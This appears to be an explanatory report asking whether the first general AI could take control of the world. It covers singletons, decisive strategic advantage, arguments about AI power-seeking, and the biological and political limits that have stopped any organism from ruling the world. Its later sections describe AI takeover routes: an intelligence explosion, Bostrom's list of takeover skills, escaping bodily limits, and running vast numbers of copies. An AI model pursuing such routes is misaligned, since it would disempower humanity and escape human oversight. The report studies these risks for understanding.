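# Could the First General AI Take Control of the World? Single Rule, Rival AIs, and the Limits on Any One Organism

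## The claim and the ideas behind it

Brian Tomasik, who writes essays about how to reduce suffering, suggested in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013, last substantially revised in 2017) that the first general artificial intelligence (AI) might take control of the world, which no single organism has ever been able to do. He spends one sentence on this suggestion, says in the next that several AIs might compete instead, and doesn't argue for either. Other writers have worked out both possibilities in far more detail.

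Tomasik asks more broadly whether competition or the deliberate decisions of a single governing structure will shape the future. Cells have cooperated to form bodies, insects to form colonies and people to form states, and he asks whether this process will end in a world government. Even if people never agree to set up a single world authority, a general AI might still bring one about.

He is cautious about this kind of reasoning. Later in the essay, when he asks whether altruism will survive competition among powerful agents, he warns that theoretical arguments "can be flimsy" and that people can often devise convincing ones for contradictory conclusions. He words the warning to cover any dramatic shift in how the world works, so it seems to apply equally to the predictions that one AI will rule and that many AIs will hold each other in check.

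In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a longer essay he began in 2014, Tomasik guesses that AI will change society gradually rather than through a sudden takeover. He thinks it perhaps more likely that AI develops in many places than that one country uses it to take over the world. He still finds a single ruler plausible in the long run. He also thinks an AI with only human-level ability might be able to take over if it could copy itself across the Internet and take control of infrastructure.

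### The main terms

In this report, a general AI is one that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, including planning and acting over long periods. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about what counts. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Other researchers told Musser that current systems still learn too inefficiently or lack a creative spark.

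The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that no generally accepted test would settle the matter. The society collected uneven results for Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

If Agüera y Arcas is right, the first general AI is already some years old, and it has not taken over the world. Tomasik's claim is interesting only under a stricter definition of general AI, which is why the one above includes planning and acting over long periods.

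A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. This is the sense that matters for arguments about control. It is close to the usual definition, which Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, gives as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. American readers may now meet the word in a much looser sense, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

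World control is the power to decide the main features of what happens on Earth and to stop anyone from taking that power away. Changing the world is not enough. An AI that started a war and wrecked civilisation would have changed nearly everything, but it might be destroyed in the same war and so control nothing.

Unilateral power is what one agent can bring about without the consent or help of other independent agents. A head of government can give orders that affect the whole planet, but only because officials and soldiers, who could refuse, carry them out. Tomasik claims that an AI might not need that kind of cooperation.

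### Singletons and decisive advantages

Tomasik uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a single world authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

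Many different arrangements fit this definition. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. However, a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

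Bostrom's least obvious example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents accept it and can check who complies, the remaining agents may benefit from joining, and the code can spread to everyone. If it also prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though it has no ruler.

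A singleton need not be oppressive. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

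Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not", partly because human political units have grown larger over the long course of history.

Tomasik cites this judgement just before making his own suggestion, but it gives that suggestion only weak support. Bostrom's hypothesis sets no date and allows any kind of singleton, including a democratic republic, so a reader could accept it fully and still think it very unlikely that the first general AI will rule the world. Bostrom does consider a singleton plausible if a breakthrough in AI gives one agency a decisive lead, since that agency could use its technology to stop others from catching up. But the agency might be a state or a small group of people, with the AI as its instrument.

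In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder might never use this advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way of using it, in which the first actor to develop sufficiently powerful AI stops every other AI programme by threat or military action and so makes its dominance permanent.

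Whether a technology gives its holder a decisive advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. So no fixed level of intelligence is enough by itself to give an AI a decisive advantage. A system that might be unstoppable as the only advanced AI might be ordinary if there were many others.

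*On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, adds a narrower term, "unilateral decisive strategic advantage". An AI has this advantage if it could take over by trying, even without the cooperation of other AIs. This is the closest term to what Tomasik had in mind. Applying it requires deciding what counts as one AI, which is awkward because many copies of a system can run at once from the same stored weights, the numbers that define the model. In a later essay, Carlsmith treats each copy as a separate AI, though he suspects this will have counterintuitive results.

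In a unipolar outcome, a single agent holds the highest level of power, and in a multipolar outcome, several independent agents do. *The polarity problem*, an essay on which outcome is safer for humanity, applies these terms to superintelligent AIs. They don't map perfectly onto Bostrom's term "singleton", because many AIs under one self-enforcing code would be a singleton, though an observer might well describe their world as multipolar.

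### Ability, motive and being first

Tomasik's sentence combines three separate questions: whether an AI could take control of the world, whether it would want to, and whether it would be the first general AI or a later, stronger system. An AI might be able to take over but not want to. The first general AI might want to but be too weak, while a later system that was strong enough might already have capable rivals.

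The usual argument for why an AI would seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI will probably do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goals, and if it has more resources and information. AIs with very different final goals may therefore share a reason to seek power, even though nobody gave them power as a goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

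Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the idea into an argument with six premises. The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build systems with the aims people intend than systems that lack those aims but still look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some of these flawed systems will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

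Critics accept the observation but dispute how much follows from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it is a large step from "power would help" to "the agent will pursue power", because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The claim that AIs will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity requires a further step, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic. Using formal decision theory, he concludes that the claim that AIs will pursue power holds "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, since an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much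 power they give without knowing what the agent wants.

Tarsney makes an exception that links motive back to ability. The argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith reaches a similar point by a different argument in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. If an AI can take over very easily and in many different ways, failure is hardly a concern, and it can probably find a route that avoids anything it is unwilling to do. A slight preference for having control is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. The example only makes sense if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Where takeover is hard, the AI has to weigh its chance of success, its dislike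 of failing, its reluctance about the methods and how satisfied it would be without trying, so it is much less clear whether it would try.

Much of the dispute about what AIs would want therefore depends on what they could do, so what follows is mainly about ability. Being first matters because it may affect ability. Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI improves extremely fast, the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage. He does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and would have changed the world that the agent had to overcome. Tomasik's version of the claim starts with a less capable AI, one that only matches people at cognitive work. That AI would start out against several billion people, so his version needs either rapid improvement after that point or a very large number of copies.

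There are four main views of what might happen. In the first, one AI gains a lead that nobody can close and rules the world. In the second, many AIs of comparable strength compete, and none of them can rule the rest. In the third, many AIs together displace people from power, either by agreement or by each going its own way, although no single AI could have done it. In the fourth, a government, a company or even one person rules through obedient AIs.

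## Why no single organism has controlled the world

Few people would dispute Tomasik's premise that no single organism has ever controlled the world, but the reasons matter because an AI would have to escape whatever has held organisms back. Some organisms have changed the whole planet, and others have spread over most of it. But a counterexample would have to be a single individual whose parts act together as one agent, and it would have to control the world, not just affect it.

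### Cyanobacteria and the rise of oxygen

Probably no group of organisms has changed Earth more than cyanobacteria, which release oxygen when they use sunlight to split water. *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event* (Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue, 2015) says they may have originated more than 3 billion years ago and attributes the rapid rise of oxygen in the atmosphere to them. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* dates this rise to about 2.45 billion years ago, when oxygen went from a few parts per million at most to probably about 1% of the atmosphere. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates its onset later, to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago.

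Oxygen reacted with methane and other gases that had kept the planet warm, which probably helped cause ice ages in which the ice came close to the equator. It was also toxic to much of the life at the time. Even the cyanobacteria had no use for oxygen and had to get rid of it to thrive (West, 2022, *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*).

No cyanobacterium controlled any of this. The oxygen came from vast numbers of separate cells, and photosynthesis may have begun as much as 600 million years before the gas built up. The cells had no common plan, and they could not stop the ice or keep other organisms from evolving to breathe the oxygen.

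### Very large and very widespread clones

A fungus is a better candidate for a single individual. Biologists often count everything that grows from one fertilised egg as one genetic individual, however large it gets. *Armillaria*, the honey fungus, spreads through soil and tree roots using root-like cords. *Coarse-scale population structure of pathogenic Armillaria species in a mixed-conifer forest* (Ferguson, Dreisbach and colleagues, 2003) describes 112 samples from dead and diseased trees across about 16,100 hectares of Oregon. The samples were grown against one another in pairs, which merge if they come from the same individual and reject each other if they don't. The largest individual covered 965 hectares, was about 3.8 kilometres across, and is between 1,900 and 8,650 years old, depending on how fast it spread. Its estimated weight is at least 7,500 tons, which would make it the heaviest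 known living thing.

But 965 hectares is only about one part in 15 million of Earth's land, and the fungus shares its forest with other fungi. Ferguson and colleagues found four other individuals of the same species there, the largest covering 260 hectares, and one individual of a related species.

The seagrass *Posidonia australis* covers more ground, about 200 square kilometres of Shark Bay in Western Australia. Edgeloe, Severn-Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Extensive polyploid clonality was a successful strategy for seagrass to expand*, sampled ten meadows and found the same clone in nine of them, over a distance of at least 180 kilometres. They estimate that the clone is at most 4,500 years old, because its underground stems grow 15 to 35 centimetres a year. It has twice the usual number of chromosomes, probably because two species crossed, and the extra chromosomes may have helped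 it cope with hot and very salty water.

The clone now consists of separate meadows, and small genetic differences suggest that mutations have built up in different parts of it. A heatwave in the summer of 2010–11 damaged these meadows too, though some have since recovered. Neither the seagrass nor the fungus has a brain, so it makes little sense to speak of either having a policy towards the rest of the world.

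The seagrass can be the largest known clone in any environment, as Edgeloe and colleagues call it, only if separate animals with the same genes don't count. Marbled crayfish are all female and reproduce without mating, so each is a genetic copy of its mother apart from new mutations. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, write that all known members of the species probably descend from an aquarium population founded in 1995. They confirmed 15 stable wild populations in nine European countries and estimated that one 9-hectare German lake held 192,000 animals, give or take 67,000.

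The clone has done even better in Madagascar. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* (Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues, 2019) reports that the crayfish arrived around 2005 and had colonised about 100,000 square kilometres by 2017. It lives there in rivers, a polluted city lake and rice fields with water at 37 °C.

The marbled crayfish is a clone, genetically close to one individual with a very large number of bodies. But each crayfish has its own nervous system and learns only from its own experience. A crayfish in Germany cannot know what is happening to one in Madagascar. The clone also owes part of its success to people who eat it. People in Madagascar catch marbled crayfish, farm them and sell them by the bag, and Andriantsoa and colleagues expect this trade to spread the clone further.

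One unusual candidate is a dog that died thousands of years ago but whose cells survive as a cancer. Canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads when dogs mate and living cancer cells move to the new host, so every such tumour descends from the cells of that one dog. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, sequenced 546 tumours from 43 countries and used their mutations to estimate that the founder dog lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia. The cancer reached the Americas about 500 years ago and then spread around the world within a few centuries, probably in dogs that travelled by ship. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports it in at least 90 countries.

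A contagious dog cancer has carried the cells of one animal to every inhabited continent, but those cells don't control anything. Tumours in different dogs have no contact with each other, and each depends on its host. The cancer largely disappeared from many Western countries during the twentieth century, when people began to manage free-roaming dogs.

Baez-Ortega and colleagues suggest that the cancer's fitness may also be declining despite its global success. They found that natural selection removes harmful mutations from it only weakly. In sexual species, mixing genes lets some offspring avoid inheriting their parents' harmful mutations. A lineage without sex tends to accumulate them, a process biologists call Muller's ratchet. The cancer does sometimes take in DNA from its hosts. It has repeatedly acquired their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy. *Horizontal transfer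 of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports that a branch known only from Nepal and India also took in a large piece of a host's nuclear DNA about 2,000 years ago, which made it less like the rest of the lineage.

### Ant supercolonies and the human species

Argentine ants cooperate on a scale that no crayfish or tumour does. They mix freely among separate nests, which together form a supercolony. *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) calls this arrangement extraordinary, and Moffett (2019) describes the invasive colonies as the largest recorded societies of multicellular organisms. The biggest supercolony stretches 1,000 kilometres through California, 6,000 through Europe and 2,800 through Australia. The Californian part alone may contain a trillion ants.

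A supercolony has many queens, and none of them directs it. Ants respond to the scents and nestmates around them, so a nest in Spain cannot react to events in California. Argentine ants also have rivals within their own species. When Giraud's team put workers from the main European supercolony together with workers from a smaller one in Catalonia, they always fought, often to the death, according to Scientific American's *Ant Supercolony Spans Thousands of Miles*. Like the dog cancer, Argentine ants needed human transport to cross the oceans.

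Humans as a species come much closer to controlling the world than any single organism has. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that people and their livestock together weigh more than twenty times as much as all wild mammals. People decide which forests stay standing and which rivers reach the sea, and no other species can stop them.

Humanity has a great deal of power over other species, but it is not a single organism and seldom acts as one agent. About 200 states pursue their own aims, and within each of them people compete for money, office and status. People are warming the climate by changing the atmosphere, as cyanobacteria once changed it. Unlike cyanobacteria, they know they are doing it, but they have still found it very hard to agree to stop.

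### What holds an organism back

An animal has one body, which can only be in one place at a time. A larger body would not help much, because signals would take too long to cross it. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal would take more than two days to travel halfway around the world. Plants and fungi spread by growing, which is far slower. At 35 centimetres a year, the Shark Bay seagrass would need about 57 million years to cover the same distance.

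Size also brings mechanical problems. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its bones rises only fourfold, so each part of the bone carries twice the load. Large animals therefore need thicker legs, or water to hold them up. They also need more food in total, though less for their weight. Across species, energy use rises roughly with body mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy needs about 1,000 times the energy.

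Many small bodies run into the same limit. Simulations by Maiakovska and colleagues suggest that crayfish numbers in the German lake could have grown exponentially for less than four years before resources ran short. *Armillaria* uses up the wood it feeds on, so it has to keep growing just to maintain itself. A resting person runs on about 100 watts, whereas human civilisation uses about 20 trillion watts, or 200 billion times as much. No person's body could supply or direct that much energy.

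Death also limits how much control one organism can gain. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, which is a short time in which to take control of the world. Some fungi and plants live for thousands of years, but they cannot plan, so the extra time doesn't help them do so.

Offspring do not solve the problem, because they inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents have learned. A young animal may copy some of its parents' behaviour, but it has to learn most of its skills from the beginning. It doesn't inherit their aims either. A human heir can use a kingdom for something that its founder would have hated. Identical genes make little difference, since two genetically identical crayfish still have separate memories and compete for the same food.

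An organism's own cells can also compete with each other. A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, and every cell division can introduce a copying error. Cancer occurs when such errors lead a cell and its descendants to multiply at the expense of the rest of the body. Even a large, old organism can keep its mutation rate very low. *Clonal evolution and genome stability in a 2,500-year-old fungal individual* (2018) describes an *Armillaria* fungus in Michigan that covers about 75 hectares and has hardly changed genetically in at least 2,500 years. But *Mosaic fungal individuals have the potential to evolve within a single generation* argues that long-lived individuals of the same species are genetic mosaics on which selection could act within one lifetime. If that went far enough, one individual would become a population of competitors.

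Trade-offs prevent any organism from being best at everything. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, leaving less for muscle and growth. The Shark Bay clone spreads well without sex, but Edgeloe and colleagues think it may be partly sterile. A single marbled crayfish can found a population because it needs no mate, but for the same reason its descendants have little genetic variety.

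Clones are vulnerable, at least in theory. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, species have to keep evolving because their parasites, predators and competitors do. A parasite that can infect one member of a clone can probably infect the others. The crayfish seem to be an exception so far, as Andriantsoa and colleagues note, but the clone is only a few decades old and that may change. An organism that became very common would also be a large supply of food for anything that evolved to eat it.

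In *One Big Organism*, Tim Tyler considers how a single planet-wide organism would have to deal with its parasites. Hosts normally evolve only enough defence to reduce parasites to a minor nuisance, because further defence isn't worth the resources it would take. An organism that wanted lasting security would have to wipe them out. Tyler thinks this is possible in principle but very hard, and points out that humans are nowhere near eliminating their own parasites.

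### How larger organisms evolved

Many of today's individuals are themselves alliances. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a series of steps in which things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. One simple cell began living inside another, and its descendants became mitochondria. Single-celled organisms evolved into animals, plants and fungi, and some solitary insects evolved into species that live in colonies where most members never breed. The book also includes among these steps the growth of human societies, which depended on language.

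At each step, cooperation may benefit the whole, but natural selection also acts on the parts, and a part that takes the benefits while putting its effort into its own reproduction should spread. The larger unit can last only if something limits this conflict. Most animals begin life as one fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically identical and have little to gain by competing. Many animals also set aside, early in life, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a mutant skin cell can't pass its mutation to the next generation. In honeybee colonies, workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Bodies kill many damaged cells before they can multiply.

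These controls sometimes fail, as cancer shows. In the dog tumour, they failed so completely that cells from one dog became an independent parasite, which has outlived that dog by thousands of years.

Competition between larger units also helps to limit selfishness among their parts. A body riddled with cancer dies, so natural selection favours bodies with better controls. The same process may protect ant colonies. *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger et al., 2006) found that Argentine ant supercolonies in their native South America are only 25 to 500 metres across. At this size they compete with one another, and a supercolony in which selfish mutants spread can lose to its neighbours. The invasive supercolonies are several orders of magnitude larger and have far fewer neighbours, so competition presumably does much less to limit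 selfish mutants.

Extending this reasoning to the whole world suggests a problem for any organism that might fill it. It would have no rivals of its own kind, so natural selection between rivals could not preserve its unity. It would have to suppress conflict among its parts in some other way. Tyler imagines a dominant organism that clones itself many times, wipes out its main competitors and then sequences the genes of all its young so that it can eliminate any mutants at birth. No organism has done anything of the kind. (Whether copies of one AI could stay united is a separate question, since they would not have to rely on natural selection.)

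Tomasik compares people in a state to cells in a body, but he notes that cells mostly follow the instructions in their shared DNA, while people keep competing within the state. This competition shapes what the state does, so a state is a rather loose individual by the standards of the major evolutionary transitions.

The history of these transitions also gives little support to the idea that a new kind of organism takes over everything. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article, points out that the abilities needed for complex bodies arose bit by bit, and that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved. Some moved into the guts of animals. Animals and plants still depend on bacteria, which remain central to the biosphere.

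### Why rulers need followers

Some people have controlled far more than they could have with their own bodies alone. Genghis Khan united the Mongols in 1206, and he and his descendants built the largest continuous land empire in history. Around 1300 it stretched from the Pacific coast to Eastern Europe and covered about 24 million square kilometres, or roughly 16% of the world's land.

At its greatest extent, the Mongol Empire covered only 16% of the world's land, and two invasions of Japan had failed. By then, the empire no longer had a single ruler. Genghis had died in 1227. When his grandson Möngke died in 1259, two of Möngke's brothers fought each other for the throne, and the empire broke into four largely independent states that were sometimes at war.

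Even at the height of their power, the khans could do very little alone. Relay riders needed weeks to carry an order from Mongolia to Eastern Europe, and governors there had to decide what to do in the meantime. Mongol armies could conquer northern China, but governing it required people who could keep records and collect taxes. For this, Genghis's son Ögedei relied on Yelü Chucai, an official who had served the dynasty the Mongols were overthrowing.

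The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He argued that the governed are always stronger, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A tyrant can force most people to obey, but only because the guards obey willingly or believe that the other guards will. A soldier who refuses an order alone is likely to be shot, but if the whole army refuses, the ruler has no one left to enforce the order.

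Dictators often have most to fear from the people closest to them. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders Milan Svolik examined in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. An army strong enough to protect a ruler from the public is also strong enough to replace the ruler. Succession poses a similar problem, because a named heir has a reason to want the ruler gone, but having no heir makes the kind of war that divided the Mongols more likely.

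So a ruler's reach, however enormous, is not unilateral power.

### Henrich on culture and intelligence

People dominate other animals even though one person can do little alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this power comes from culture accumulated over many generations, and that the usual explanation, greater intelligence, is mostly wrong. In his account, individuals are clever largely because they have learned from that culture.

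Part of his evidence is what happens to capable people who lose access to the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to eat nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha used for flour, but did not follow all the steps that make it safe. They ate large amounts and grew weaker until they died. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The procedure for preparing nardoo safely took generations to develop, and Burke and Wills could not work it out in the few weeks they had left.

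Henrich also draws on an experiment by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Adults would certainly beat chimpanzees at most of these tasks, but they have had years of schooling and practice, so comparing them with chimpanzees would not separate intelligence from culture.

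If Henrich is right, a large, well-connected population should be better at inventing and keeping techniques because its members have more people to learn from. He has argued that Tasmanians lost complex tools, and perhaps stopped fishing, after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. This part of the case is weaker, since Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the theory and the archaeological evidence for it in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016).

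In *The cognitive niche*, Steven Pinker (2010) gives individual intelligence more credit. He argues that people evolved to reason about cause and effect, which lets them devise traps, tools and poisons faster than other species can evolve defences. He thinks language and cooperation evolved together with this ability, so he and Henrich disagree mainly about emphasis. Somebody had to notice that one way of preparing nardoo was better than another, even if nobody invented the whole procedure.

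People draw two opposite lessons about powerful minds from Henrich's argument. One is that even a brilliant mind is weak alone. Much of what a society knows is in the habits of its workers and the design of its tools, and nobody has written all of it down. New knowledge often requires slow experiments as well as thought. A very intelligent newcomer might therefore, like Burke and Wills, reason well about a world it did not know how to live in.

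The other lesson is that culture is powerful, but people are limited by how little of it each can absorb. A person spends decades learning one trade or science, passes on part of it through speech and writing, and then dies. A mind that could hold a whole culture and copy it without loss would not have this weakness, so digital copying is important to the argument that an AI could take over. Such a mind would be more like a whole society with a single set of aims than like one explorer.

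Henrich's evidence is not enough to decide between these lessons, because it all comes from minds that learn slowly and die. The answer depends on how much of human culture a mind could learn from records and how much it would have to learn by acting in the world.

### The limits together

| Limit | How it restrains an organism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One body in one place | It can act only where it is, and signals and growth are slow | The largest known *Armillaria* is 3.8 km across |
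| Energy and size | Large bodies need stronger support and more food, and populations run short of resources | A resting person runs on about 100 watts |
| Lifespan | Death cuts long plans short | The longest documented human life lasted 122 years |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive genes but not knowledge or aims | Marbled crayfish share their genes but not their memories |
| Mutation and internal conflict | Parts change and may multiply at the expense of the whole | Cancer |
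| Trade-offs | Strength in one trait has a cost in another | The Shark Bay seagrass spreads widely but may be partly sterile |
| Predators, parasites and rivals | Other organisms adapt to whatever succeeds | Argentine ants fight rival supercolonies |
| Dependence on followers | Soldiers, officials and heirs can refuse or rebel | Insiders removed 205 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's study |
| Dependence on culture | One mind can learn only a small part of what a society knows | Burke and Wills starved where the Yandruwandha lived well |

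## The case that one AI could take control

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

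Good thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not predict that it would take over. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote him often leave out that condition. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had already written that the intelligence explosion might bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not.

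Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked for more than twenty years on the case in which Good's condition fails. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the explosion as a kind of reinvestment. An AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, much as a firm puts its profits back into the business, and the speed of growth depends on the returns. He calls working out those returns an open problem.

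Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if an intelligence explosion took AI from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to undergo one would almost certainly finish before any other had started. He lists six skills that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, breaking into computers, developing technology and earning money. An AI would not need all six at the start, because one good enough at improving itself could acquire the rest.

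According to *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, he calls these skills superpowers only when an agent is substantially better at them than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with all six superpowers could therefore take over almost by definition, so the main dispute is whether any AI would get that far ahead.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AIs rather than writing their aims line by line, so a superintelligence would probably have aims that nobody intended. It would not need to hate people to harm them. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. He and Yudkowsky do not claim to know how it would win. They compare the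 situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where a person can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

### Which limits an AI escapes

Most of the limits on organisms come from having a body. An AI can run in many data centres at once and act through any machine it can reach. A signal in an optical cable takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the world, while a signal in the fastest nerve fibres would take about two days. Bostrom calculates that a brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet and still meet that limit.

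An AI still needs energy, though it can use far more than the 100 watts of a resting person because it can draw on power supplies that people have built. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 10 million resting people. But somebody has to build the power stations, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that growth depends on making real objects, and that a machine that could design a better mousetrap still could not make one. Robots may remove that obstacle, but they won't remove shortages of land, materials and energy.

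Software does not age. Chips fail after some years, but an AI's weights can be copied to new ones, so in principle it could follow a plan for centuries. Its owner can still destroy it by deleting every copy.

Unlike biological inheritance, copying an AI also passes on knowledge, because the new copy starts with everything stored in the original's weights. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that merge their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has just learned. Merging would require a common format for memories, which he thinks some digital minds would lack. It is much less certain that the copies would keep the same aims.

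Mutation should be a smaller problem for an AI than for an animal. A computer can check each copy against the original and correct any errors, so an AI's lineage doesn't have to decay as the dog cancer may be doing. But copies that learn different things or edit themselves differently could still come into conflict.

Some trade-offs remain, since a larger model costs more to run, but an AI has more ways around them than a brain does. It can add hardware, and it can change part of its own design, test the result and undo the change if it fails, which nobody can do with a brain. It could also think faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through about 2 billion cycles, or ten million times as many. The difference in the speed of thought is much smaller, because billions of neurons work in parallel. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's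 chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may often have to wait for the physical world.

Other AIs, companies and states could still attack an AI or outgrow it. Identical copies of an AI would share the same flaws, as biological clones do, so an attack that works on one copy would probably work on the others. But the AI might repair the flaw within hours, while biological clones would need generations to evolve a defence.

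An AI could have copies of itself do much of the work that human rulers need soldiers and officials to do. Bostrom points out that the parts of an AI need not have preferences of their own, so a competitor would have no disgruntled employees to bribe. But copies cannot guard a building or repair a power line without robots. Until there are enough robots, an AI seeking power has to rely on people, who can change their minds.

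The last limit is how little of a culture one mind can absorb. An AI can read more than a person could in many lifetimes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. But it cannot read what nobody has written down, and it has to wait for the results of physical experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster does not make a crop ripen sooner or shorten a ten-year study of a drug's side effects, although good simulations might replace some experiments.

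### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could overpower humanity by outnumbering people, even if they were no cleverer. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations, meaning basic calculations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run at human speed. The computing used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is roughly 300 million years. The same amount of computing could run 300 million copies for one year each.

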